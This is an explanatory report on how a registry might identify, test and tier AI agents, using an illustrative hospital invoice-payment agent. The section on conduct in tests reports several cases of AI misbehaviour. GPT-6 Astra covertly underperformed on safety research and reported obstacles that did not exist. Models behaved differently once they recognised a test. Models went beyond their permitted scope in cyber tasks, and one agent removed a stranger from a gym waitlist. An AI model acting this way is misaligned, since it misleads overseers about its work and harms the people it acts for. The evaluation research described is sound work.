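Mathematics can replace part of the chip maker's role. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BAID, a system that makes the program itself the agent's identity. The agent's owner computes a program commitment, a short value tied, like a hash, to one exact program. The agent's identifier combines this commitment with a hash of the agent's configuration, the owner's identifier and a name. BAID stores the identifier on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter.

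The agent then runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that a program with a given commitment returned a certain output for certain inputs. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private inputs or running the program again. If a thief steals the hospital's signing key and installs different code, the thief can still sign messages, but the new code has a different commitment and can't produce a valid proof under the old identifier. Each proof also contains a check of the previous one, so an attacker can't skip an approval step or reorder the steps.

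*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* objects that a zero-knowledge proof about a code file does not establish anything about the instance a user is talking to. BAID partly avoids this problem because it proves individual executions, but the network would have to require a proof with every payment order. If it required one only at login, the hospital could run the approved program to log in and a different one afterwards.

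Lin and colleagues measured the overhead on an ordinary Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Running the program | Making the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the owner's face | 9 ms | 15 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Check the configuration | 13 ms | 31 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn of the task | 17 ms | 40 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 38 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
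| Third turn | 15 ms | 38 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The five steps take under three minutes in total, nearly all of it spent making proofs. That delay is acceptable for an invoice but may be too long for two agents negotiating a price. The proofs grew by about 250 KB at each step, although the paper's appendix describes their size as constant. The face check suits a personal assistant better than an agent used by a hospital department with several staff.

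The bigger limitation is that the proof does not cover the language model. BAID's agent calls a remote model, and the system proves that the reply came from the provider's server and that nobody altered it on the way, but not which model wrote it. Proving the model's computation is possible in principle, but Chauvin and colleagues note that an existing method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

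### Detecting a substituted model from its replies

In the hospital's third case, the model runs behind an interface. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why an outsider has trouble detecting that the provider has substituted another model. The customer sees neither the weights nor the provider's machines. A dishonest provider can recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can also mix replies from both models, so that most come from the genuine one.

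*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem among unofficial resellers. The paper audited 24 endpoints (addresses through which software reaches a model) from three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The audit used fingerprinting, which involves sending chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, accuracy fell from 83.82% with Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash to about 37% with the resold versions. The paper cautions that a fingerprint match supports but does not prove a model's identity. A hospital that buys directly from a model's developer probably faces less risk than these figures suggest.

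If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its replies with the provider's. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues take one reply from the provider and many from the local copy, score them all, and record where the provider's reply ranks. The ranks spread evenly if the two models are the same, so a skew suggests a substitute. The test assumes the auditor knows the provider's settings.

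In practice, honest providers use different settings and rarely document them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. A genuine copy of the model reads each reply and computes how surprising it is. A token is a word or part of a word. For a reply of *L* tokens, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprise the model would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. A change in settings tends to shift the scores of all replies together, whereas a substitute model leaves a few individual replies with very high scores. The test therefore first adjusts for the common shift by fitting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. It then counts the replies with a score above 3. If there are more than honest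 settings would explain, it flags the endpoint.

Mei and colleagues tried this with 200 requests. A substitute answered about 10% of them, and the table shows how often the test detected the substitution.

| Model the customer pays for | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
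| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test wrongly flagged ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in provider fees. With short replies and the same allowance for honest settings, Zhu and colleagues' test and an older one detected none of the 10% substitutions that Mei and colleagues used for comparison. But the new test is clearly weak at detecting close relatives of the genuine model, such as an old release, which is a likely substitute.

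The test also works poorly for the hospital's second case. On short replies, it flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. This is partly by design, since Mei and colleagues count some lower-precision copies as honest service. A registry that treats each precision as a new version would not.

When the weights are secret, an auditor can still check whether a model has changed by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and request one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because the provider processes each request alongside others and on different chips, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests that the model has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14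 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

Over more than four months, they watched 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They could not confirm any of these changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not answer. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses single-token prompts but looks only at the token that comes back. It searched for suitable prompts on 131 commercial endpoints.

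This kind of monitoring is useful to the hospital even though it can't identify the model. If the probabilities shift a month after approval, the registry's test results may no longer apply, and the hospital can ask the provider why. The provider could resolve the uncertainty by running its model in a trusted execution environment and supplying an attestation with its replies. The hospital could then replace "unknown" in its manifest with a measurement that the network can check.

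### A perfect match with a faulty agent

Even if the hospital's files match, the processor's report is genuine and fresh, and the provider has attested its model, the agent may still pay the same invoice twice, because version 3 already had that fault when the registry recorded its hashes. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a trusted execution environment runs whatever code it receives and cannot verify that the agent's intent is legitimate.

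In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an invoice. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, agents resisted 51% of these attacks with no defences and 52% with every blocking check on. The attacks did not change the model, the tools or the system prompt, so all three still matched the approved versions.

Hash checks can even delay a fix. If the finance department finds that a badly worded sentence in the prompt causes the double payments, correcting it changes the hash, and the corrected agent cannot start until the registry approves version 4. Until then, the faulty version 3 still passes the check. Testing how each version behaves is the only way to show whether it pays invoices properly.

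## How are limits on behaviour stated and tested before approval?

The hospital promises the network that its agent will pay no more than 5,000 euros on one invoice and will ask a person when an invoice looks suspicious. The bank can enforce the limit by rejecting larger payments. Nothing outside the agent can enforce good judgement about suspicious invoices, so the registry has to predict from tests how the agent will behave.

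### Enforced limits and predicted conduct

A sponsor can have other software enforce limits on tools, data, spending and running time. For example, the harness refuses tools that are not on the list, the agent's account has no access to patient records, the bank rejects orders above 5,000 euros, and the agent's login expires every evening. An examiner can check each limit almost exactly by reading the settings and then trying to break the rule. To test the spending limit, the examiner can submit an order for 5,000 euros, which the bank should accept, and one for 5,000.01, which it should reject. These two orders are nearly enough because the rule only compares two numbers, and nothing the model writes can change the result.

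A promise that an agent will ask about suspicious invoices has no clear boundary to test on either side. The registry can't test every possible invoice, and the model may respond differently to the same one on different days. The registry can only test a sample and estimate how often the agent gets it wrong.

The wording of a limit does not show whether it is enforced or only predicted. If the 5,000-euro ceiling exists only in the system prompt, it is a prediction that the model will obey it. Even if the bank enforces the ceiling on each payment, the agent could pay a 9,000-euro invoice in two parts unless the bank also ties payments to invoice numbers and caps the daily total.

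Sponsors can turn some predictions into enforced limits. The bank can reject payments to any account that is not on the approved list until a person signs, instead of trusting the agent to ask about changed bank details. It can also reject an invoice number that the hospital has already paid, which would stop the double payments in version 3. In January 2026, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published a framework for agents that also calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for tests of policy adherence and tool use before deployment. Sponsors should probably turn as many predictions as they can into limits and test only the rest.

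### AgentRiskBOM and delegated authority

A list of components shows that an agent has a payment tool, but not how much it may pay or who has to agree. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a file that records this delegated authority and refers to ordinary bills of materials for everything else. The file lists the agent's autonomy level, the risk tier of each tool, what the agent's logins give it access to, what it remembers, which actions need approval, whether an emergency stop exists, and which events are logged.

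An agent's authority can grow while its code and model stay the same. Someone at the hospital might give the payment tool permission to add new payees. Dutta and Moharir tested whether software could catch such changes. They wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 random edits to them, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their program found all 33 edits and classified each correctly.

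That result is of limited value because the program was comparing two versions of a structured file. If the hospital widens the tool's permissions without updating the file, the program won't detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. A registry could reduce this weakness by filling in the file from the settings at the bank and in the harness instead of asking the hospital.

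The researchers also compared what share of the applicable types of risk a reviewer could notice from each kind of document. The share was 100% for AgentRiskBOM, 10.5% for a software bill of materials and 20.9% for an AI bill of materials. The researchers chose both the risks and AgentRiskBOM's fields, so a high score was to be expected.

Their scoring formula combines autonomy, the most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, outside exposure, memory and weak governance into a number out of 100. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a similar order (correlation 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", only 46% of the time. A registry could use such scores to decide which applications to examine first, but it shouldn't approve or refuse an agent because of its label.

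Dutta and Moharir argue that a team deciding whether to connect an agent to its systems needs a description of the agent's configuration more than a benchmark. In the hospital's case, the network needs both, because the file shows that the agent could send a fraudster up to 5,000 euros, but only trials can show how often it would.

### Autonomy levels and certificates

How much an agent does alone is partly a design choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. Their five levels follow the user's role:

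| Level | User's role | How an invoice agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk processes the invoices and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the invoices, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and regularly asks the clerk for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs a signature |
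| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

The hospital's agent is at level 4, since it pays ordinary invoices alone and needs a person for a new bank account.

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent in a private test deployment, along with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests, then issues the certificate or sends the case back for revision. The developer must repeat the procedure if the agent's tools or surroundings change.

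One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise, it repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who gives advice, and the user's involvement keeps increasing until the agent passes. The testers then use logs of what the user did to determine the level.

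This procedure doesn't separate how much help an agent needs from how much it does without asking. An agent that pays the wrong suppliers without asking anyone would fail the first round, and could be given a lower autonomy level than a competent agent. A more useful test for a payment agent would count how often it went ahead when it should have stopped. Feng and colleagues present the evaluation as an early idea and have not tested it.

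Users may also approve requests without reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes classifying an agent by its approval log rather than its settings. If reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them, a person really is approving each action. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in a higher autonomy tier. An institution can test its reviewers by inserting harmless but wrong proposals and stopping any they approve before the agent acts on them.

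### Claims that a test can refute

"This agent is reliable" is too vague to test. Hsu, a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues replace it with a claim limited to stated conditions. For a deployed agent $D$, they write the scope of the claim as

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

For the hospital, the parts might be:

- $T$, the autonomy tier: the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when certain triggers occur.
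- $O$, the operational design domain, meaning the setting in which the claim holds: euro invoices from approved suppliers.
- $A^+$, the permitted actions: read invoices and purchase orders, record payments, and pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice.
- $A^-$, the prohibited actions: add payees, change access rights, write to suppliers or create other agents.
- $C$, the control envelope: the bank's ceiling and account list, the payment log and the off switch.

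Each part can be tested. The claim about the setting is false if the agent carries out a payroll request that arrives among the invoices. The claim about controls is false if the ceiling appears in the hospital's documents but not in the bank's running configuration. For platforms where staff build many agents, Hsu and colleagues want software to make disallowed actions unavailable, because a written policy forbids them without preventing them.

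The Profile also contains "floors", conditions that the agent either passes or fails. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sorts alerts about possible financial crime, and a floor forbids it from inventing facts in its summaries. An agent that fails a floor gets no Profile, however good its average results are. The hospital's agent might handle 299 of 300 test invoices perfectly and still get no Profile because it tried to pay an unapproved account on the other one.

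A Profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment. At level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The autonomy tier, setting, actions and controls each get their own level, and the Profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. So the hospital could not use an independent test of the bank's ceiling to make a self-reported claim about autonomy look stronger.

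The paper is a working draft from September 2026. Its programme of trials with real institutions has not yet shown whether two banks would describe the same agent the same way. The paper also does not specify who would qualify as an independent assessor.

### Trial tasks and whole runs

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) makes a trial task part of registration. The agent's creator chooses conditions from a library, such as completing a purchase, and signs the application. The agent then performs a dummy task inside a trusted execution environment. Independent verifiers compare the record of the run with the conditions. If they agree that the agent met them, the system stores a signed proof on a blockchain.

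The proof would be good evidence that the agent can do the task, because one success shows this, but very weak evidence that the agent will not do something else. The creator also chooses the conditions, so the hospital could leave out the one about paying twice. A registry that borrowed this design should choose at least some of the conditions itself and keep the task secret until the run. Goenka and colleagues have not yet measured how the system performs or how well it resists false claims.

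A test that checks only the outcome can miss serious faults in how the agent reached it. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* mentions an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. The invoice agent could likewise pay the right supplier after reading files it had no reason to open.

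IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation launched a starter kit for testing agents on 14 October 2026. Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made along the way, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* describes four steps: identify risks such as unauthorised actions, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The tests should cover the whole run, including the agent's reasoning.

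IMDA also named the first five companies it has accredited to test AI systems for others. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*, accreditation lasts one year and covers only the kinds of test a company has shown it can do. That limit would matter to a registry because a company that is good at finding security holes may know little about payment errors.

### What 300 clean trials show

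Suppose a laboratory gives the hospital's agent 300 invoices and it handles all of them correctly. If the agent mishandles a fraction $p$ of invoices, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for about 30 trials or more. The last column assumes the hospital pays 300 invoices a day.

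| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Mishandled invoices at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 285 a day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 29 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every three days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a month |

300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. The true rate may be far lower. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the laboratory would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back down to 1%.

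The formula also holds only if the test invoices resemble the real ones. If only three of the 300 had changed bank details, the bound for that situation is 63%, however well the agent did on the rest. The laboratory should therefore test each dangerous situation separately, with a few hundred cases for each. Fifty copies of one invoice with different dates do not count as 50 independent trials, because an agent that misreads one will probably misread them all. The average failure rate is also a poor guide to the risk from a fraudster, who can keep changing an invoice until one gets through.

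Sponsors can also choose which results to submit. An agent that fails 1% of the time will pass a 300-trial test without a failure about once in 20 attempts. A sponsor that runs the test 14 times therefore has roughly an even chance of getting at least one perfect result to submit. The registry should either choose who runs the trials or require the results of every attempt.

### Conduct in tests and conduct in use

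All these numbers measure how the agent behaves during testing. They apply to its daily work only if it behaves the same way there, and recent results give reasons to doubt that it does.

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation in coding tasks, so that each task looked like either safety research or research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

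Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points when the researchers excluded them. It was 4.7 points after they also excluded runs in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help, and shrank to 0.75 only when they removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities strategically, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Much of the work involved tasks such as training models to evade monitoring. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, and that OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which staff had first noticed the problem.

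Paying invoices rarely raises ethical doubts, so a registry shouldn't expect a gap this large in the hospital's agent. OpenAI's experiment also didn't compare tests with real use. But it showed that a model's performance can depend on wording that a tester would consider irrelevant, and that the model's output may not disclose the difference. If a laboratory labels its files "fraud test", its results may not hold for unlabelled invoices.

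A model may also recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3. But The Decoder reports that covert actions increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have appeared only in tests. The problem has since grown. According to the newsletter Transformer, an earlier Astra model mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this limited the value of its tests. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of recognising tests, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it is also more likely to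 leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Two tests of the same limit can rank models in opposite orders, so a registry that relies on only one may reach a different conclusion about which model keeps to its limits better than if it had used the other. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the models would stay within scope in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to the summary of its results in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

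Astra went out of scope far less often when the institute told it that anything not on the list was forbidden. The hospital should likewise list the permitted actions and state that all others are forbidden. The laboratory can also make its trials harder for the agent to recognise by replaying the hospital's past invoices through the agent's usual tools, with a copy of the payment tool that records orders without sending money. The agent may still behave worse after approval, so the network should set enforced limits that allow for this. If the bank caps the agent's payments at 50,000 euros a day, the hospital can't lose more than that in a day, even if the agent behaves much worse than the trials predicted.

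## How much evidence should a registry demand for a given task?

The bank's cap of 50,000 euros a day lets the network accept weaker proof of good behaviour than it would otherwise need. To define its evidence tiers, a registry has to estimate the harm each task could do and decide how much risk to tolerate, knowing that sponsors gain by making their tasks look harmless.

### What makes a task sensitive

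The evidence a registry demands should depend first on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong catalogue price wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a wrong payment can lose 5,000 euros. Whether the harm can be reversed also matters, since a supplier will usually refund a duplicate payment but a fraudster won't return the money.

The sooner someone detects a mistake, the fewer times an agent can repeat it. A persistent fault can affect one day's payments if staff check them every evening, but about 20 times as many if they check once a month. For a payment agent, the registry can combine these factors into one figure, the exposure, which is the most money the agent could lose before someone notices and stops it, minus whatever the hospital could recover.

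The data an agent touches and the number of people it affects are harder to express in euros. An agent that writes letters to patients moves no money, but it could send a medical record to the wrong person, and the hospital can't undo that once the person has read it. An error could harm one patient if it is in a single letter, or thousands if it is in the template. A registry could estimate fines and compensation, but only very roughly. It is probably better to put every agent that can read patient records in the top tier, regardless of how much money it handles.

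Sensitivity is also separate from the autonomy levels described earlier, since an agent that works entirely alone may only be looking up prices.

### A limit on expected risk

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a rule for deciding which agents to certify. They model a user, a company that provides an agent, and a platform where the user has an account. If the platform can refuse any agent, providers invest too little, because the platform can shut them out after they have spent the money. If users can bring any agent, providers spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Under the compromise they favour, the platform can't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets a published risk standard, but it may refuse any other agent.

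The standard is a limit $\bar{K}$ on expected risk. An agent qualifies if

$$K(i) = \frac{\rho_0}{1 + \rho_1 i} \le \bar{K}$$

where $i$ is how much the provider invests in the agent, $\rho_0$ is the risk with no investment, and $\rho_1$ is how effectively investment reduces it. Solving for $i$ gives the least a provider must invest:

$$i \ge \frac{\rho_0/\bar{K} - 1}{\rho_1}$$

In their simulations, Zhang and Xu set $\rho_0$ to 0.15 and $\rho_1$ to 2. A risk limit of 0.10 then requires an investment of 0.25, and a limit of 0.05 requires 1, so halving the tolerated risk quadruples the investment. If the cost rises with the square of the investment, as Zhang and Xu assume when they compare providers, it increases sixteenfold. They chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from any real platform, but each further cut in risk plausibly costs more than the last.

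If the limit is too strict, providers give up on certification and the platform can refuse them all again. If it is too lenient, the platform has to admit unsafe agents.

### The limit for the hospital's agent

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the agent pays 40 invoices a day, each for the full 5,000 euros, and staff check the payments every evening. (The earlier example of 300 invoices a day included many small ones.) There is no daily cap yet, so the exposure is 200,000 euros. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent mishandles an invoice, and assume that the hospital then loses the full amount. If the network tolerates an expected loss of 1,000 euros a day, the agent qualifies when

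$$40 \times 5{,}000 \times p < 1{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.5\%$$

By the formula for clean trials, a laboratory would need about 600 invoices without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. The bank's cap of 50,000 euros limits the agent to ten such invoices a day. This raises the limit on $p$ to 2% and reduces the number of clean trials needed to about 150.

The registry should state the period its tolerance covers. A loss of 1,000 euros a day may sound acceptable, but it adds up to 250,000 euros over 250 working days.

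The expected loss also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the hospital would lose one invoice about every five days. It would have the same expected loss if there were a 0.5% chance each day that a fraudster took over the agent and stole all 200,000 euros. Trials on ordinary invoices can't estimate the chance of a takeover, so a registry should limit the largest possible loss as well as the expected one. More frequent checks also reduce the loss from a takeover, because staff can stop it partway through the day.

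### Shutting out good agents

Tests sometimes give the wrong answer. Zhang and Xu show that, to be confident in its decisions, a certifier must in effect apply a stricter limit than the one it published. The table shows how much stricter the hospital's 0.5% limit could become in practice. It compares the 600-trial test with a longer one that allows a few failures but that an agent exactly at the limit is about equally likely to pass.

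| True failure rate | Should it pass? | Chance of no failures in 600 trials | Chance of at most 4 failures in 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | 55% | 95% |
| 0.4% | Yes | 9% | 10% |
| 0.6% | No | 3% | Under 1% |
| 1% | No | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

An agent that is five times safer than necessary fails the shorter test almost half the time. The longer test mostly corrects this, but it takes more than three times as many trials, which small developers would find hardest to afford. If testing costs 30,000 euros, that is 30 euros per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers and 10,000 euros per customer for a developer with three.

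Zhang and Xu include such a fixed cost in their model. They warn that certification can become a barrier to entry if the standard is needlessly costly or opaque, or if the platform controls it without review. They recommend published standards, refusals based on evidence, and a right of appeal for developers. They also recommend monitoring, liability and suspension for dangerous agents that pass by mistake.

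A registry could also let developers gather evidence while their agents work under low limits. After 150 clean trials, the hospital's agent could start with the 50,000-euro cap and make ten full-size payments a day. If it made no mistakes for 45 working days, it would have the other 450 results it needs to qualify without the cap. Those results would count only if staff checked every payment and the agent's version stayed the same. Fraud attempts may be too rare in 45 days to show how the agent handles them, so a laboratory would still have to test that separately.

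### Grading devices and people

A number of trials is only one kind of evidence. Several existing schemes grade proof of identity instead, which a registry also needs.

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, ranks agents by where they keep the secret key that identifies them. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it is not an adopted standard. It has five tiers:

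| Tier | Where the key is | Difficulty of creating many identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in the computer | Highest, because each identity needs its own chip |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | High, because each identity needs its own card or key |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | Medium, because the quality of proof varies by manufacturer |
| Virtual | A simulated security chip on a virtual machine | Medium, but whoever runs the virtual machines can create more |
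| Declared | Ordinary software | Lowest |

The ranking is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Drake suggests that a high-security financial service might accept only the sovereign and portable tiers, while a public chat service might accept all five and limit how fast agents in each tier could send requests.

This would work badly for the purchasing network. If the hospital runs its agent on a rented cloud server, the agent would probably be in the virtual tier, whereas a fraudster's agent with a cheap USB key would be in the portable tier. The financial service in Drake's example would refuse the hospital and admit the fraudster. Drake anticipates part of this problem, calling the tier "a starting signal, not a verdict" and noting that a declared agent with years of good conduct deserves more trust than a new one with a chip. The record also doesn't have to include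 a contact address for a human operator, so even a sovereign agent may have nobody who answers for it.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, define three identity assurance levels, which grade proof that a person using government systems is who they claim to be. At level 1, the issuer checks a person's basic details against reliable records. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a more careful check that it belongs to the applicant. At level 3, the applicant also meets a trained member of staff in person and provides a biometric, such as a fingerprint. Under the 2025 revision, a single document of "superior" quality can be enough evidence for level 2.

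To choose a level, an agency first considers what could go wrong if someone compromised the service. It then considers the risks the identity system itself would create at that level, as NIST explains in its slides on the revision. Afterwards, it monitors fraud, failure rates and how long the checks take. An agent registry could use the same procedure, because the registry would then have to count the honest applicants it turns away. The registry could also require level 2 for the hospital manager who signs the application.

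### Letting the relying party decide

A single assurance level can hide what a relying party wants to know. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) presents an identity service that gives the relying party separate proofs instead. The ten types of proof include a government ID check, a company login, a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device), a live interview and a history of activity on GitHub. A relying party might require an ID check, a passkey and a conversation with a helpdesk. xChk verifies the proofs and can tell the user whether they meet these requirements, but the relying party decides whether to grant access. The user chooses which proofs to disclose, and by default the relying party must first prove that it controls its web domain.

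The collections currently describe only people. AI agents use a separate part of xChk, which allows an action, forbids it or sends it to a person for approval. An approval covers one specific action and lasts about 15 minutes. MacGuire documents only one outside service that uses the xChk login, so it is too early to know whether many relying parties would write sensible policies of their own.

Letting each member decide how much evidence to demand from an agent makes most sense when that member bears the loss. A supplier that accepts an order from a poorly identified agent may lose the goods. But if the supplier also lets that agent invoice other members through the supplier's account, those members may lose money because of a policy they didn't choose. For a shared network, the registry should set a minimum for each task and let members demand more.

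### India's rules for trading algorithms

India already has tiered registration for software that acts with other people's money. In February 2025, its securities regulator, SEBI, issued *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, a circular on programs that buy and sell shares for ordinary investors. Its requirements depend on who wrote the program, how fast it trades and whether its user can see how it works.

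Investors who write their own trading programs must register them only if the programs place more than ten orders per second, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE). Mint's *Understanding NSE's new framework for retail algo trading* explains that slower programs are exempt from registration, but their orders still carry a generic tag.

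Brokers need the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to investors, and its approval for any later change. SEBI distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and replicate, from "black box" ones. Exchanges must offer a fast track for some types, such as algorithms that only execute orders. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. Exchanges test algorithms in simulation, monitor their orders and can halt any of them with a kill switch.

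An agent built on a large language model would presumably count as a black box. If SEBI's rule applied to the hospital's agent, changing the model would require a new registration even if the agent's task stayed the same.

The order rate is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much an investor could lose, because a slow program can still place one very large order. Some of the evidence is also weak. NSE asks providers to declare any cyber or technical incidents from the previous three years, but accepts a statement on the provider's letterhead without an auditor's confirmation.

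SEBI postponed the start of its rules from August to October 2025. Most brokers still needed more time to change their systems, so SEBI (2025) set April 2026 as the date when the rules would apply to all of them. Executives blamed the amount of technical and compliance work, according to Mint's *Why are brokerages struggling to implement algo trading for retail investors?*. By March 2026, brokers were competing to build their own algorithms (Mint, *Sebi's algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies*). This competition is consistent with the worry that registration favours large firms. However, the rules also let brokers host other companies' algorithms, and slowing growth in derivatives trading gave brokers another reason to look for new products.

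### Three tiers for the purchasing network

A registry could turn the hospital's figures into an illustrative set of tiers. Each tier includes the evidence from all lower tiers. The tolerated loss is still 1,000 euros a day.

| Tier | Example task | Exposure per day | Failure rate must be below | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up prices and draft orders for a person to sign | Up to 1,000 euros | No limit | Proof of the hospital's identity, and a manifest that may contain "unknown" |
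| 2 | Pay invoices under a bank cap of 50,000 euros a day | Up to 50,000 euros | 2% | Matching file hashes, an examiner's review of the prompt and the bank's settings, and about 150 clean trials |
| 3 | Pay 40 invoices of 5,000 euros a day | Up to 200,000 euros | 0.5% | A signed report from the processor on the running code, and about 600 clean trials at an independent laboratory |

An agent in tier 1 can't lose more than the tolerated amount even if it fails every time, so the registry needs to know who its sponsor is but doesn't need to test its performance. If a task's exposure is above 200,000 euros, the registry could ask the hospital for lower limits instead of adding a fourth tier. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open agent registries, would also match checks to the value at risk.

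Requirements jump at the boundary between tiers. A sponsor whose agent needs 55,000 euros a day has to meet the same requirements as one whose agent needs 200,000, so it has a reason to look for a way into tier 2.

### How risky agents get into low tiers

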